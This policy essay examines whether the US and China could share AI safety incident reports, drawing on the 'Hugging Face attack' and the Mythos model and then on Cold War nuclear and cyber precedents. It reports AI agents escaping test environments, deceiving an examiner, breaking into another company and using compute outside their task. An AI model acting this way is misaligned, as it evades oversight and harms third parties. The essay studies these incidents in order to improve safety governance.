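US officials reacted quickly. Ten days after the announcement, Boak and O'Brien (2026) reported in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* that Susie Wiles planned to discuss the model with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. On 24 April a Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda for Trump's visit to Beijing. Julian Gewirtz, a former China director at the National Security Council, said that Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials had earlier mocked AI safety. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, he attributed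 the change of attitude directly to Mythos and dated it from when Anthropic began briefing people on what the model could do.

Technical detail probably contributed to this, but other things happened at the same time. JPMorganChase was among the first organisations to get access, so an official who suspected Anthropic of exaggerating could ask a bank that had used the model. Anthropic was also holding back a product it could have sold widely, which made its warning more believable. American banks were also at risk themselves. The Los Angeles Times reported that Scott Bessent was spooked after meeting the heads of leading American banks about their vulnerabilities, and then advised his colleagues that the government should review future models. Few senior officials are likely to have read a technical post about software flaws, so hearing from people who had read it or used the model probably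 counted for more.

Chinese organisations had no access to Mythos, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for it, according to Brookings. Yet ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated Chinese reactions, found few commentators who openly doubted the model's abilities. One reason may be that several of the flaws Mythos found were in open-source software such as OpenBSD, where programmers anywhere can inspect the repairs.

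The commentators disputed what the announcement meant. Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs, suggested that Anthropic could make money by charging companies for protection. China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC complained that Glasswing's members would get help repairing their systems while Chinese companies had to find the same flaws alone. Li (2026), at a Chinese research institute, wrote in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* about power concentrating in a few technology companies and the danger of sharper rivalry between states.

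Officials' views are harder to establish. Matt Sheehan, who follows Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told ChinaTalk in May that he had heard conflicting accounts from people who deal with the bureaucracy. Some said officials saw Mythos as one more cyber problem, while others said it had shaken them. According to a Bloomberg report relayed in The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, by August officials feared that the United States could turn Mythos into an offensive weapon, and they resented Anthropic's refusal to let China use it even for ordinary purposes.

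The evidence convinced many Chinese readers that the model was powerful, but not that they shared a problem with the Americans. This is understandable, since most of the published detail was about breaking into software. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) argued that policymakers should stop viewing the model only as a tool for misuse. The preview had also escaped its test environment, which supported this argument, but the escape received much less attention.

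A briefing on the Hugging Face attack could go wrong in the same way. If the Americans spent an hour on the software flaws that the agents exploited, Chinese officials would hear a description of an American cyber weapon. To convey the loss of control, the Americans could instead explain how the agents organised themselves, why they tried to deceive the examiner and why staff did not stop them sooner. Much of that material is also safer to share.

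Xi Jinping referred explicitly to "loss of control" in his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. Mythos probably sped up the shift towards discussing this risk, but the shift had already begun. Chinese standards bodies had given the subject more prominence in a risk framework published in September 2025, although DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference treated Xi's reference as new. People involved in the framework told Sheehan that September that they had put loss of control on the agenda and did not yet know what they thought about it.

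### Who should be in the room

Logs are useless to an official who cannot read them and has nobody trustworthy to read them for him, so the choice of delegates matters almost as much as the choice of documents. In the worked example, that official would stay at 18% no matter how much evidence the Americans brought.

Brookings advises both governments to pair senior officials with technical experts. In July it reported a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. His presence would give the meeting authority but could also make it more political. Brookings recommended that the Americans send someone of equal rank, along with specialists from the main agencies. Paul Triolo, an analyst it quoted, thought political weight would help only if both sides also brought "real cyber, AI, intelligence, and lab-level expertise".

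Proposals differ somewhat on whether companies should take part. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want government technical experts to hold the conversation. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, Singer (2026) would have the government work closely with developers, because they know their products best and can recognise a trade secret before an official discloses it. He would still exclude some subjects, including any specialised biological knowledge that developers feed into models and how testers prompt models to disclose sensitive data.

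Singer's approach suits an incident briefing better, because government experts would struggle to answer questions about decisions made inside OpenAI. But he also warns officials to be aware of the companies' own interests, and OpenAI's engineers would be explaining their employer's failure to a foreign government. An investigator from METR or Redwood should therefore join them, along with someone from CAISI who has checked the main findings. A Chinese delegate could then put the same question to people with different reasons to answer carefully.

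Beijing would have a similar difficulty with its own experts. A contributor to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* pointed out that the people in China who know enough to brief the government also have a stake in the AI race. An engineer from a commercial lab might play down an incident that could lead to stricter regulation. China also has safety researchers, who would be better placed to brief the government. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and its director, Zhou Bowen, leads a working group on safety standards. Asia Society suggests watching whether the government includes Zeng Yi, who runs a safety institute in Beijing and has advised the United Nations.

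The specialists should probably meet first, for a day or more, without the senior officials. The Chinese specialists could then explain the incident privately to their own side that evening. A Chinese minister is more likely to believe a Chinese scientist who has spent a day questioning the Americans than to believe the Americans themselves.

Technical evidence may also work better alongside other kinds of argument. In April 2026, three American specialists made the case about loss of control of AI to audiences in Shanghai and Beijing, and they described the trip in *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026). Mark Beall drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint, Karson Elmgren explained methods of monitoring AI systems, and Steven Kelly presented a method for spotting early warning signs, based on intelligence practice. They found that the three approaches together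 made a more complete argument than any one alone. This is their own assessment, and they do not report whether any listener changed their mind, but it is a reasonable warning against sending only engineers.

### What one incident cannot show

Even a perfect briefing on the Hugging Face attack would leave Chinese officials unsure how often similar attacks happen. The 700 agents involved communicated with each other and followed common plans, so the attack is closer to a single event than to a sample of 700 separate decisions. It also happened in unusual conditions, with the safeguards off and many tasks that may have been impossible.

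To estimate how often such incidents happen, the listener would need to know how many comparable tests ended without trouble, which companies rarely have a reason to announce. If the Americans could say that agents had tried to escape in, for example, three of 2,000 similar test runs, that figure would be more useful to a Chinese regulator than a second dramatic story.

Chinese systems may not behave in the same way. Chinese developers train their models differently and connect them to different tools, so their agents could be more or less likely to break out. The lack of reported cases is not very reassuring, because a laboratory that does not look for this behaviour is unlikely to find it until it causes damage. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that Chinese laboratories test for extreme risks far less than American ones do, partly because they spend so much effort complying with their government's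 other rules.

The best evidence would come from Chinese laboratories testing their own models, and they would need to run many tests. A laboratory that saw no escape attempts in 300 independent tests could conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate under those conditions was below about 1%, using the common statistical rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of tests. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the week of the attack. At a rate just under 1%, that many agents could still make hundreds of attempts.

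## Would Beijing believe the disclosure and share in return?

Most Chinese coverage of the Hugging Face incident accepted that OpenAI's agents had broken into the company. Much of it concluded that American AI was dangerous, though the Center for American Progress wanted a briefing to lead Beijing to a different conclusion. Beijing would probably believe the facts more readily than it would trust American officials' motives. Getting a similar account of a Chinese accident in return would be harder still, because Chinese companies publish little about their failures and the Chinese government has not said what it would share.

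### Xi and the party press

Xi Jinping has spoken fairly directly about losing control of AI. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, he urged countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to the translation in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). He also called for technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. The Hugging Face attack almost certainly did not prompt the speech, because Hugging Face had announced it only the day before and OpenAI did not admit its part until the 21st.

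MIRI, an American non-profit that warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, compiled these statements to show that China might cooperate, so they are not a balanced sample. In one of the older statements, from July 2023, Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, warned the Security Council that AI could become a "runaway wild horse" and said that people must be able to stop it. Ten months later, according to American attendees, the Chinese delegation in Geneva dismissed much the same worry as academic. Chinese diplomats evidently knew the idea already, which supports Daniel Remler's suspicion that their lack of interest was partly a negotiating position.

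The strongest language came in November from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI might develop unintended goals and could even threaten human survival. The essay gave no example and did not mention Hugging Face. *Qiushi* republished the passage on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), an extract that left out the essay's complaints about export controls.

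Elsewhere in the essay, Qing Yuan complained that countries have no common standard for which software flaws to report, when to act on them or how to disclose them. In 2026, according to the essay, a single flaw in widely used open-source models hurt companies in dozens of countries, and conflicting rules and poor information sharing delayed the response. This is close to an argument for the AI incident channel, but the essay recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. It also blames unnamed countries' export controls for making joint risk assessment difficult. An official following the essay could justify either using the channel or putting it off.

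The foreign ministry has been no more specific. On 28 September, a reporter suggested to its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, that the new channel looked more like the limited alert system Washington preferred than the broad multilateral approach China had always supported, and asked whether China was changing its position. Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) reports that Guo did not answer directly and repeated that the United Nations should be the main forum. Xinhua's Japanese-language *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reports that he also connected the AI dialogue to a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", a phrase Xi also used with Trump in Shenzhen. Beijing officially wants reciprocity, but nobody has explained what that would mean for incident reports.

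Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wrote that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the talks, which left the Americans to propose most of the topics (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026).

### The two conditions

The clearest Chinese terms for talks appeared on 30 August, four days after the full reports on the Hugging Face attack, in the commentary *Anthropic得了美国病* ("Anthropic Has Caught the American Disease", 2026). Its publisher, Yuyuan Tantian, is a commentary channel of the state broadcaster CCTV that officials often use to signal policy thinking, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026).

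Most of the piece attacks Anthropic for collecting users' data and letting its coding tool act without asking permission. Near the end, it sets two conditions.

The first is that the two countries must separate real security threats from ordinary technological competition. The writers objected that Washington calls Chinese models a threat because they are cheaper and more open, and they wanted a scientific definition that both sides could accept. They also suggested that the two countries could jointly test and restrict any capability that really could cause serious damage.

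The second condition is that American rules must bind American companies first. The writers argued that Washington should investigate its own firms and make them accept outside audits before it asks China to limit releases or disclose risks. They complained that the June executive order had cut the government's early access to new models from 90 days to 30 and kept it voluntary.

A briefing on the Hugging Face incident would partly meet both conditions. The attack was clearly a security threat, and no Chinese competitor was involved. OpenAI had also let outside investigators in and allowed them to publish. A Chinese official could fairly reply that OpenAI had volunteered for this and negotiated the terms, and that no federal law had required it. Yuyuan Tantian did not mention the incident, though it would have supported the second condition better than most of the examples it gave.

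Within four weeks, Beijing had agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel, although Washington had imposed no new audits on American companies. The conditions may therefore have been an opening bid. But Yuyuan Tantian had said only that *substantive* discussions must wait, and Beijing may not consider anything so far substantive. In that case, Chinese officials could bring up the conditions again as soon as the Americans asked for something, such as slower development.

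Xie Hui, a researcher at the China Institute of International Studies, a foreign ministry think tank, made a milder version of the argument in *中国AI威胁论* (Xie, 2026), which attacks the idea that Chinese AI is a threat. Xie wanted countries to discuss specific risks based on facts and to apply the same standards to everyone. A documented break-in meets that test much better than a forecast about superintelligence.

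### What the scholars would accept

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University called in May for an exchange of incident reports, with conditions that AI Safety in China summarises in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The exchange would have to run in both directions, and China would not accept being the passive subject of risk assessments that the United States had designed alone. Cai also wanted to limit the exchange to high-risk matters, including cyberattacks and loss of control, so that neither government could use AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models or scientific contacts.

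A briefing where Americans explain their own failure and take questions should not violate Cai's first principle, because it makes China the examiner, but a reporting form written in Washington might violate it.

Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's at Tsinghua, thinks the channel can work without trust. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), he said both sides need only acknowledge "the existence of shared vulnerabilities". George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consulting firm, said of the AI talks in the same article that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built".

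Both could be right, because acting on a warning takes much less trust than acting on an explanation. Suppose checking a country's networks costs a hundredth of the damage an escaped AI agent would do, and would prevent that damage. A Chinese official should then order the check even if the American warning has only a 2% chance of being true. But regulating Chinese laboratories differently because of what Americans say about their own would take much more confidence.

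Xiao gives another reason for a channel that does not depend on trust. If a faulty AI system damaged another country's networks, that country might mistake the damage for a deliberate attack and retaliate before anyone established the cause. She suggests starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. She also advised both governments not to announce new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting, which is what the US Commerce Department did in November.

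None of these scholars speaks for the government, and those who want a dialogue are more likely to write about it for foreign readers. Still, their proposals fit the September agreement, and Sun's argument would suit officials who want to use the channel without appearing to trust Washington.

### How China received the incident

The technical coverage was sober. *Science and Technology Daily* said researchers could no longer avoid asking how to detect such behaviour in time, or how to stop agents from amplifying risks by working together. In a separate article, the newspaper interviewed Huang Wenhong, who works at a research institute under the industry ministry. He recommended treating every AI agent as a possible insider threat and giving it as few privileges as possible, according to ChinaTalk.

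Zhou Hongyi, co-founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, worried most about the agents' persistence. He pointed out that a human hacker gives up after several hundred failures, but an agent can fail ten thousand times and still get in on the next attempt. He also wanted companies to report AI incidents more rigorously and to separate confirmed facts from speculation. He saw the main lesson as the need for banks, hospitals and security teams to have models they can run on their own computers, rather than any superiority of Chinese models over American ones.

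Other coverage made the comparison that Zhou played down. State-led accounts on the social network Weibo promoted hashtags about OpenAI losing control of its model and Hugging Face asking a Chinese model for help. Anquan Neican, a cybersecurity think tank, concluded that Chinese models were better at cyber defence. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), a report for the party-run *Global Times*, cites one expert who said that the incident exposed structural flaws in America's closed approach to AI. It also cites Liu Dian of Fudan University, who said that the two countries should work together on risk monitoring and security response.

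ChinaTalk cautions that Beijing did not necessarily order the patriotic version, since nationalism attracts readers. The pattern also predates the incident. On 15 July, the day before Hugging Face announced the attack, an article by the Xinhua reporter Zhang (2026), *全球亟须加快完善人工智能治理体系*, used Anthropic's Mythos and an agent tool nicknamed "lobster" as examples of AI's dangers and praised Chinese open models as a benefit to the world.

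The incident is poor evidence that Chinese AI is safe, because nobody gave a Chinese model the same test with its safeguards off. The openness that made GLM-5.2 useful to Hugging Face's investigators would be just as useful to an attacker. Some evidence suggests that Chinese models are unsafe. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that a Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan tested five leading open-weight models and found early ingredients of a loss of human control.

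Both kinds of coverage treated the attack as real, and the patriotic version depends on it having happened. An American briefer might therefore meet a Chinese official who believed the whole account but thought it was an American problem. Spending the whole session on OpenAI's mistakes would confirm that view. The briefer would do better to concentrate on conditions that could recur in any laboratory, such as impossible tasks and alerts that staff explain away.

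Even well-informed people had an incomplete picture of the incident. On 3 September, a week after the full reports came out in Chinese, Xiao described it as one agent that reportedly escaped and was finally contained with a Chinese model's help. About 700 agents took part, and the published record does not show that the Chinese model, GLM-5.2, stopped them. Talking with the investigators could correct such misunderstandings faster than another report.

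### Distrust of the messenger

Chinese writers are more suspicious of what American companies predict than of what they admit. An analysis from Fudan University reports that observers connect Anthropic's call for a slowdown with its plans to list its shares. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed measures in September to widen America's lead over China, the telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang called his rhetoric hostile and groundless in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). An article from Tsinghua CISS, the centre where Xiao and Sun work, argues more generally that talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" presents American technology giants as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it.

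The distrust extends to engineers. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, wrote in a widely shared blog post that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the best AI available to everyone. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of the post. Beijing would need to send people like Liu to a technical briefing.

An admission of failure is more credible than a forecast, because OpenAI gained nothing obvious from disclosing that its agents had attacked another company. A suspicious reader could still say that OpenAI was advertising its agents' capabilities. Sending government officials instead of company staff would not remove the suspicion. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* describes how Chinese media used the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic to argue that nobody can trust American AI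 systems if the government can demand unrestricted access to them.

### What Chinese companies disclose

People who doubt that Beijing would share in return can cite *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China*, which reviewed thirty AI companies in the two countries. It found that 60% of the American companies and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information on new risks involving their products, services or customers. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, published the review on 17 December 2025 through its AI programme, AI Imperative 2030.

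The published summary does not name the companies, give the number from each country, explain how the reviewers chose them or define "detailed". Since 60% of the American companies has to be a whole number, there must have been 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 of them, which leaves between 5 and 25 Chinese companies. A result of zero would be striking for 25 companies but not for five. AI Imperative 2030 also campaigns for the United States to win the AI race, so it had a reason to prefer this result.

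The measure is also broader than incident disclosure. A report on how criminals had misused a company's chatbot would presumably count, even if the company had never disclosed an escape from its laboratory. The gap between the two countries is probably real, but the review is weak evidence of its size and even weaker evidence of what Beijing would tell Washington in private.

At least one Chinese company has disclosed something comparable to the Hugging Face attack. In a technical paper from the same month, Alibaba researchers reported that an agent called ROME had behaved dangerously during training without being instructed to. It reached outside its test environment and used computing power for purposes unrelated to its task. The researchers first mistook the alerts for an ordinary security problem and only later traced them to the agent, much as OpenAI's responders did in July. The damage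 seems to have been far smaller, and the account is a short passage in a long paper about training methods. But Alibaba published it voluntarily, months before OpenAI's incident.

Chinese developers have become more open since then, mostly about testing. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases, apparently all Chinese, between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only about 31 of them (3.6%) came with a published safety report. In the following weeks, Tencent issued an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside evaluations of extreme risks, the first from a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek hired an outside assessor to examine whether people could lose control of its V4 Pro model. Moonshot reduced its newest model's hacking ability, and Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before releasing the weights in stages.

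These changes are welcome, but a safety report describes what a model might do, and a company can publish 81 pages on that without disclosing a single actual incident. The reports would still make an exchange easier, because Chinese companies now employ people who have measured these risks and could discuss them with Americans.

### What each government would gain

Beijing and Washington would both rather receive warnings than send them, though for somewhat different reasons.

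| | Reasons to want the other side's warnings | Reasons to send its own | Reasons to stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | The most capable models are American, and China cannot inspect them | To show that an accident was not an attack, and to be treated as an equal | An admission could support American restrictions on Chinese models |
| Washington | Chinese open-weight models can run anywhere, and Chinese companies disclose less | To persuade Beijing that the risk is real, often with facts that are already public | Fear of helping a competitor it accuses of copying American models |

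Beijing has a serious reason to stay silent, because disclosing an accident could strengthen the case for an American ban on Chinese models. According to Chen and colleagues, reports in July suggested that Washington was considering such a ban after Moonshot released Kimi K3, and almost 200 American technology companies objected. If Beijing had reported that month that a Chinese model had escaped, supporters of a ban would have quoted the report. American companies face embarrassment and lawsuits when they disclose an accident, but they have less access to the Chinese market to lose, because Anthropic and others already keep Chinese customers out.

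Beijing may well worry more about an accident in an American laboratory than in a Chinese one, since American companies have the most capable models and sometimes test them with the safeguards off. Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported a different fear, that somebody would use Mythos against China on purpose. An official with that fear might wonder whether a notice about an American "accident" was an excuse prepared in advance. Technical traces that Chinese engineers could check would matter more to that official than reassurances.

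Fear of American AI would explain why Beijing wants to receive warnings, but not why it would send any. Chinese leaders would also need to worry about their own laboratories. Thorbecke argues that the party's preoccupation with control gives it little reason to tolerate AI systems that nobody controls. That preoccupation is a good reason to prevent accidents at home, but it could just as easily lead the party to hide them from foreigners.

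In ChinaTalk's judgement, the matter was also not urgent for Beijing at the end of the summer. It cited Kyle Chan of Brookings, who expects China to act seriously only once it sees AI safety as a domestic priority, as happened with climate policy. Several things have changed since then. In September, China issued version 3.0 of its AI safety framework, which explicitly covers loss of control, and in November officials announced plans for a law covering AI systems from development to retirement. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, has said that AI systems that can improve themselves will require international cooperation. The *Qiushi* essay is part of the same shift.

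The planned law will be a better guide to Beijing's priorities than the essay. China's present reporting rules might not cover a case in which an agent deceived its developer but caused no damage. If the law requires laboratories to report such cases, Beijing will at least have information about them to share.

Each government could find out sooner whether the other would answer questions. American specialists could explain the Hugging Face attack, and their Chinese counterparts could explain what happened with ROME. Both accounts are already public, so neither side would have to reveal a new secret, and the exchange would meet Cai's demand for reciprocity. Beijing has left crisis calls unanswered before and might refuse. That would also be informative, because a government that will not discuss an accident the public already knows about is unlikely to volunteer information about one it has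 kept secret.

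## What happened when rival states shared safety information before?

American officials have been passing safety information to rival governments since the early 1960s. Some of these exchanges made the other country's nuclear material or satellites safer, while others ended in accusations of spying or failed in their first crisis. The outcomes depended a good deal on what the two sides shared, what they held back and whether the recipient could use it.

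### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without a code from higher command. President John F. Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962 to keep a rogue officer or an ally from using one without his approval. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been just as dangerous to Americans, so his administration let Moscow learn of the idea. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's top lawyer, mentioned the locks in a speech at an arms control conference in Michigan. The Americans kept the designs and codes secret.

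The Soviet Union later fitted its own locks, though outsiders cannot tell how much the American hint contributed. Nobody could cancel this exchange afterwards, because Soviet engineers had already learned the idea.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compared American decisions about sharing nuclear safety technology in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). He argues that the difficulty of sharing depends largely on how complex the technology is. For a simple device, the sender can explain the general idea, and the recipient's engineers can work out the rest without seeing the sender's weapons. For more complex systems, experts have to pass on practical know-how that is hard to write down and hard to share without revealing how the weapons work. Sharing these systems therefore depends on trust between the two countries' specialists, which takes years of contact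 to develop.

Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, relates that Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, toured China's nuclear test site in 1982 as a private citizen. His hosts asked him to take home a request for help with permissive action links. Energy Department officials refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it.

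That reading was debatable. The treaty forbids nuclear powers to give nuclear weapons to anyone or to help countries without them build their own. But a lock is not a weapon, and China already had nuclear weapons, having tested its first bomb in 1964. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

In a 1994 paper for the Energy Department, Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, wrote that he and his colleagues had concluded that China built its nuclear weapons mainly to be reliable and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. The weapons apparently lacked "one-point safety", which prevents a significant nuclear blast if the explosive inside accidentally goes off at a single point. Chinese scientists had made some overtures about working together on weapons safety, but the State Department limited the first projects to nonproliferation and safeguarding nuclear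 material.

The two safety measures fit Ding's argument well. An engineer can describe a lock without describing the bomb, but one-point safety depends on the bomb's design, so they couldn't teach it usefully without also teaching warhead design.

The refusal may not have kept the locks from China for long. Hecker suggested in a 1994 paper that China might already have received help with them from Russia. If so, the Americans protected very little and gave up a chance to learn how China controlled its weapons.

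### The laboratory exchanges

American and Chinese weapons scientists built up years of contact, and by the mid-1990s they had a formal programme. Specialists from the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories worked mainly with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons.

According to *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998), the program's main project was a joint demonstration of how to guard and track nuclear material. The Chinese provided a vault-type room near Beijing, the material and the measuring equipment. The Americans brought sensors, an alarm computer and accounting software. The two sides held the week-long demonstration in June 1998 for Chinese officials and nuclear industry managers. They also compared computer models of how radioactive material spreads through the air. Eighteen Chinese scientists attended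 an American workshop on how weapons scientists help enforce export controls.

Both governments withheld a good deal. Officials from six American departments and agencies supervised the programme, which did not cover weapons design. China had let Americans visit its test site, but the Energy Department refused a Chinese request to visit the one in Nevada. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests turned down a joint study of tremors from mining. Prindle reports that it feared inadvertently revealing information that others could use to work out the size of past tests. Data on mining blasts would be harmless by themselves, but American analysts could use them to learn how the local rock carries shock waves.

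The institute's caution was reasonable, because both countries also used these contacts to gather intelligence. In 1982, Agnew brought rock samples home from the test site for Los Alamos to analyse. Three of the five Americans who visited the site in 1990 worked in intelligence analysis, and Hecker believes their hosts knew it.

The programme ended because of a separate scandal over China's alleged theft of American warhead designs. In 1995 a Chinese man walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, one of the most advanced American warheads. A select committee of the House of Representatives, chaired by Christopher Cox, was investigating exports of missile technology and widened its inquiry to cover the laboratories. Its 1999 report, the Cox Report, concluded that China had stolen design information on American warheads. *Cox report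 and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, a rebuttal, says the committee also portrayed the exchanges as uncontrolled, and maintains that elaborate controls had been in place from the start.

A panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the evidence for the intelligence agencies in April 1999 and found that China had obtained classified information by spying, which probably sped up its weapons work. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also advised the government to assess the value of the scientific contacts separately, since they could help with safety and nonproliferation. Congress and the administration largely ignored this advice. American agencies discouraged further contact, and China broke off relations with the laboratories.

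The Cox Report embarrassed the Chinese scientists too. Chinese media repeated its charges, and according to Hecker much of the public came to believe that the country's celebrated weapons pioneers had relied on stolen secrets. When the Americans tried to resume the programme in 2003, the general in charge of China's weapons research wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, the head of the American nuclear weapons agency, could get the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". The Obama administration did not provide the letter either. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reported that the physicist Hui Zhang had called for starting again with less sensitive subjects, but the weapons laboratories never resumed the programme.

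Cooperation with China's civilian nuclear institutes recovered within a few years. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the United States and China improved security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material. They then set up a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing, which opened in 2016. This cooperation has since weakened too. In July 2026, NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, held talks at the centre between experts from both countries. It said that strategic competition had derailed official engagement (NTI, 2026).

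China evidently used what it learned about guarding nuclear material. Hecker found security at Chinese nuclear sites lax or non-existent in 1994 and much better over some 40 later visits. He had an interest in defending the exchanges, since he promoted them and had led one of the accused laboratories, but he also openly describes what else the Chinese gained. In his view, they cared less about particular facts than about how Americans ran a scientific laboratory, and China later rebuilt its weapons academy along similar lines. The Chinese learned this partly by visiting the laboratories and partly from published research and scientists who had studied in the United States.

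Document checks would not catch that kind of learning. An American official could remove every sensitive number from a briefing on the Hugging Face incident, and Chinese engineers might still learn how a leading laboratory divides its work and makes decisions. They could learn most of it more easily by hiring a former employee, so the risk justifies keeping visits short and on the subject but is a poor reason on its own to refuse a briefing.

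Hecker's experience also suggests that technical meetings can change minds. In 2004 his Chinese colleagues told him that nuclear terrorism was a problem for other countries, not China. They came to see it as China's problem too after several visits and workshops, which covered the attacks of 11 September 2001 and nuclear material left at a Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The approaching Olympics probably helped, because China would have had to deal with any attack there. Chinese officials who regard loss of control over AI as an American failing might also change their minds, but one briefing is unlikely to be enough.

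Ending the exchange did little to isolate China's weapons scientists. Hecker searched Russian publications and found that the Chinese scientists had been working with Russian weapons laboratories since 1992, on subjects relevant to weapons and seldom on safety. That work continued after the Americans left.

### The cyber agreement with Russia

A later agreement with Moscow, which Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin announced on 17 June 2013, was closer to what Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI. *Joint Statement by President Barack Obama and President Vladimir V. Putin* (Obama and Putin, 2013) described the dangers as criminal and terrorist as well as political and military, so each government could present the agreement as protection against outsiders.

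Diplomats call such arrangements confidence-building measures. They are limited steps, such as exchanging information, that lower the risk of misunderstanding between rivals without restricting their forces or technology. The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* sets out three lines of communication, each for a different purpose.

| Line | Who would use it | What it would carry |
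|---|---|---|
| Technical exchange | The two countries' computer emergency response teams | Regular information on malicious software that seemed to come from the other's territory |
| Nuclear risk reduction centres | Duty staff at the State Department and the Russian defence ministry | Formal inquiries about serious cyber incidents |
| Voice line | The White House cyber coordinator and a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council | Direct talks in a crisis |

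Separating technical exchanges from ministerial ones was sensible because engineers could share technical traces regularly without involving a minister, and ministers could ask about a frightening incident without waiting for the engineers. Neither government shared its intelligence sources or information about its own hacking operations.

A working group meant to deepen the cooperation first met in Washington in November 2013. The relationship was already in trouble by then. Edward Snowden, who had leaked secrets about American electronic surveillance, had arrived in Moscow after the deal, and Obama had cancelled a summit, according to PIR Center, a Russian think tank. RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, reported that after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States pulled out of meetings of the commission to which the working group belonged, and the commission came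 to a standstill. There is little public evidence of how much the emergency response teams exchanged.

The link between the nuclear centres, which had existed since 1987, survived. Both countries staffed it around the clock for arms control, and neither had to renew it for cyber security. But according to officials cited by The Independent, the Obama administration did not use it for a cyber incident until October 2016, after American agencies had concluded that Russia was interfering in the presidential election.

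Messages went through on the line, and Russia replied. The Senate Intelligence Committee later counted eight messages, four from each side, and found substantive information in only three. The United States sent technical details of the activity it had seen. Russia denied any connection with that activity and said it had been a victim of some of it too.

James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, testified after the election that the activity seemed to have declined, CyberScoop reported. This is weak evidence that the hotline message of 31 October worked, because Obama had already warned Putin in person in September and American agencies had publicly accused Russia on 7 October.

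American officials also disagreed about what it meant to use the line. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, told the committee that using it was not an escalation, since the Russians had often complained that Washington did not use official channels. But Lawfare, a website on national security law, quoted one senior official as saying that "the fact that we used this channel was part of the messaging". The comment suggests that when a line stays idle for three years, the first message will seem alarming whatever it says, and a sender who wants to avoid alarm may decide not to send it.

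The exchange was also an accusation against Russia, which had good reason to deny it. When a state reports an accident at home, the recipient has nothing to confess. The AI incident channel could still prompt the same kind of denial from Beijing if Washington used it to report an attack by a Chinese model.

American and Russian officials tried again after Joe Biden met Putin in June 2021, this time focusing on ransomware gangs. In January 2022 Russia's security service said it had arrested members of one gang at American request. That month Digital Watch's *Cyber detente and the Biden-Putin Summit* described six months of clear progress but left open whether it would outlast the growing crisis over Ukraine. Russia invaded the following month and the cooperation collapsed, but the arrests had shown that Moscow could act on shared information when it was willing to arrest the culprits.

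### Hotlines and the maritime agreement

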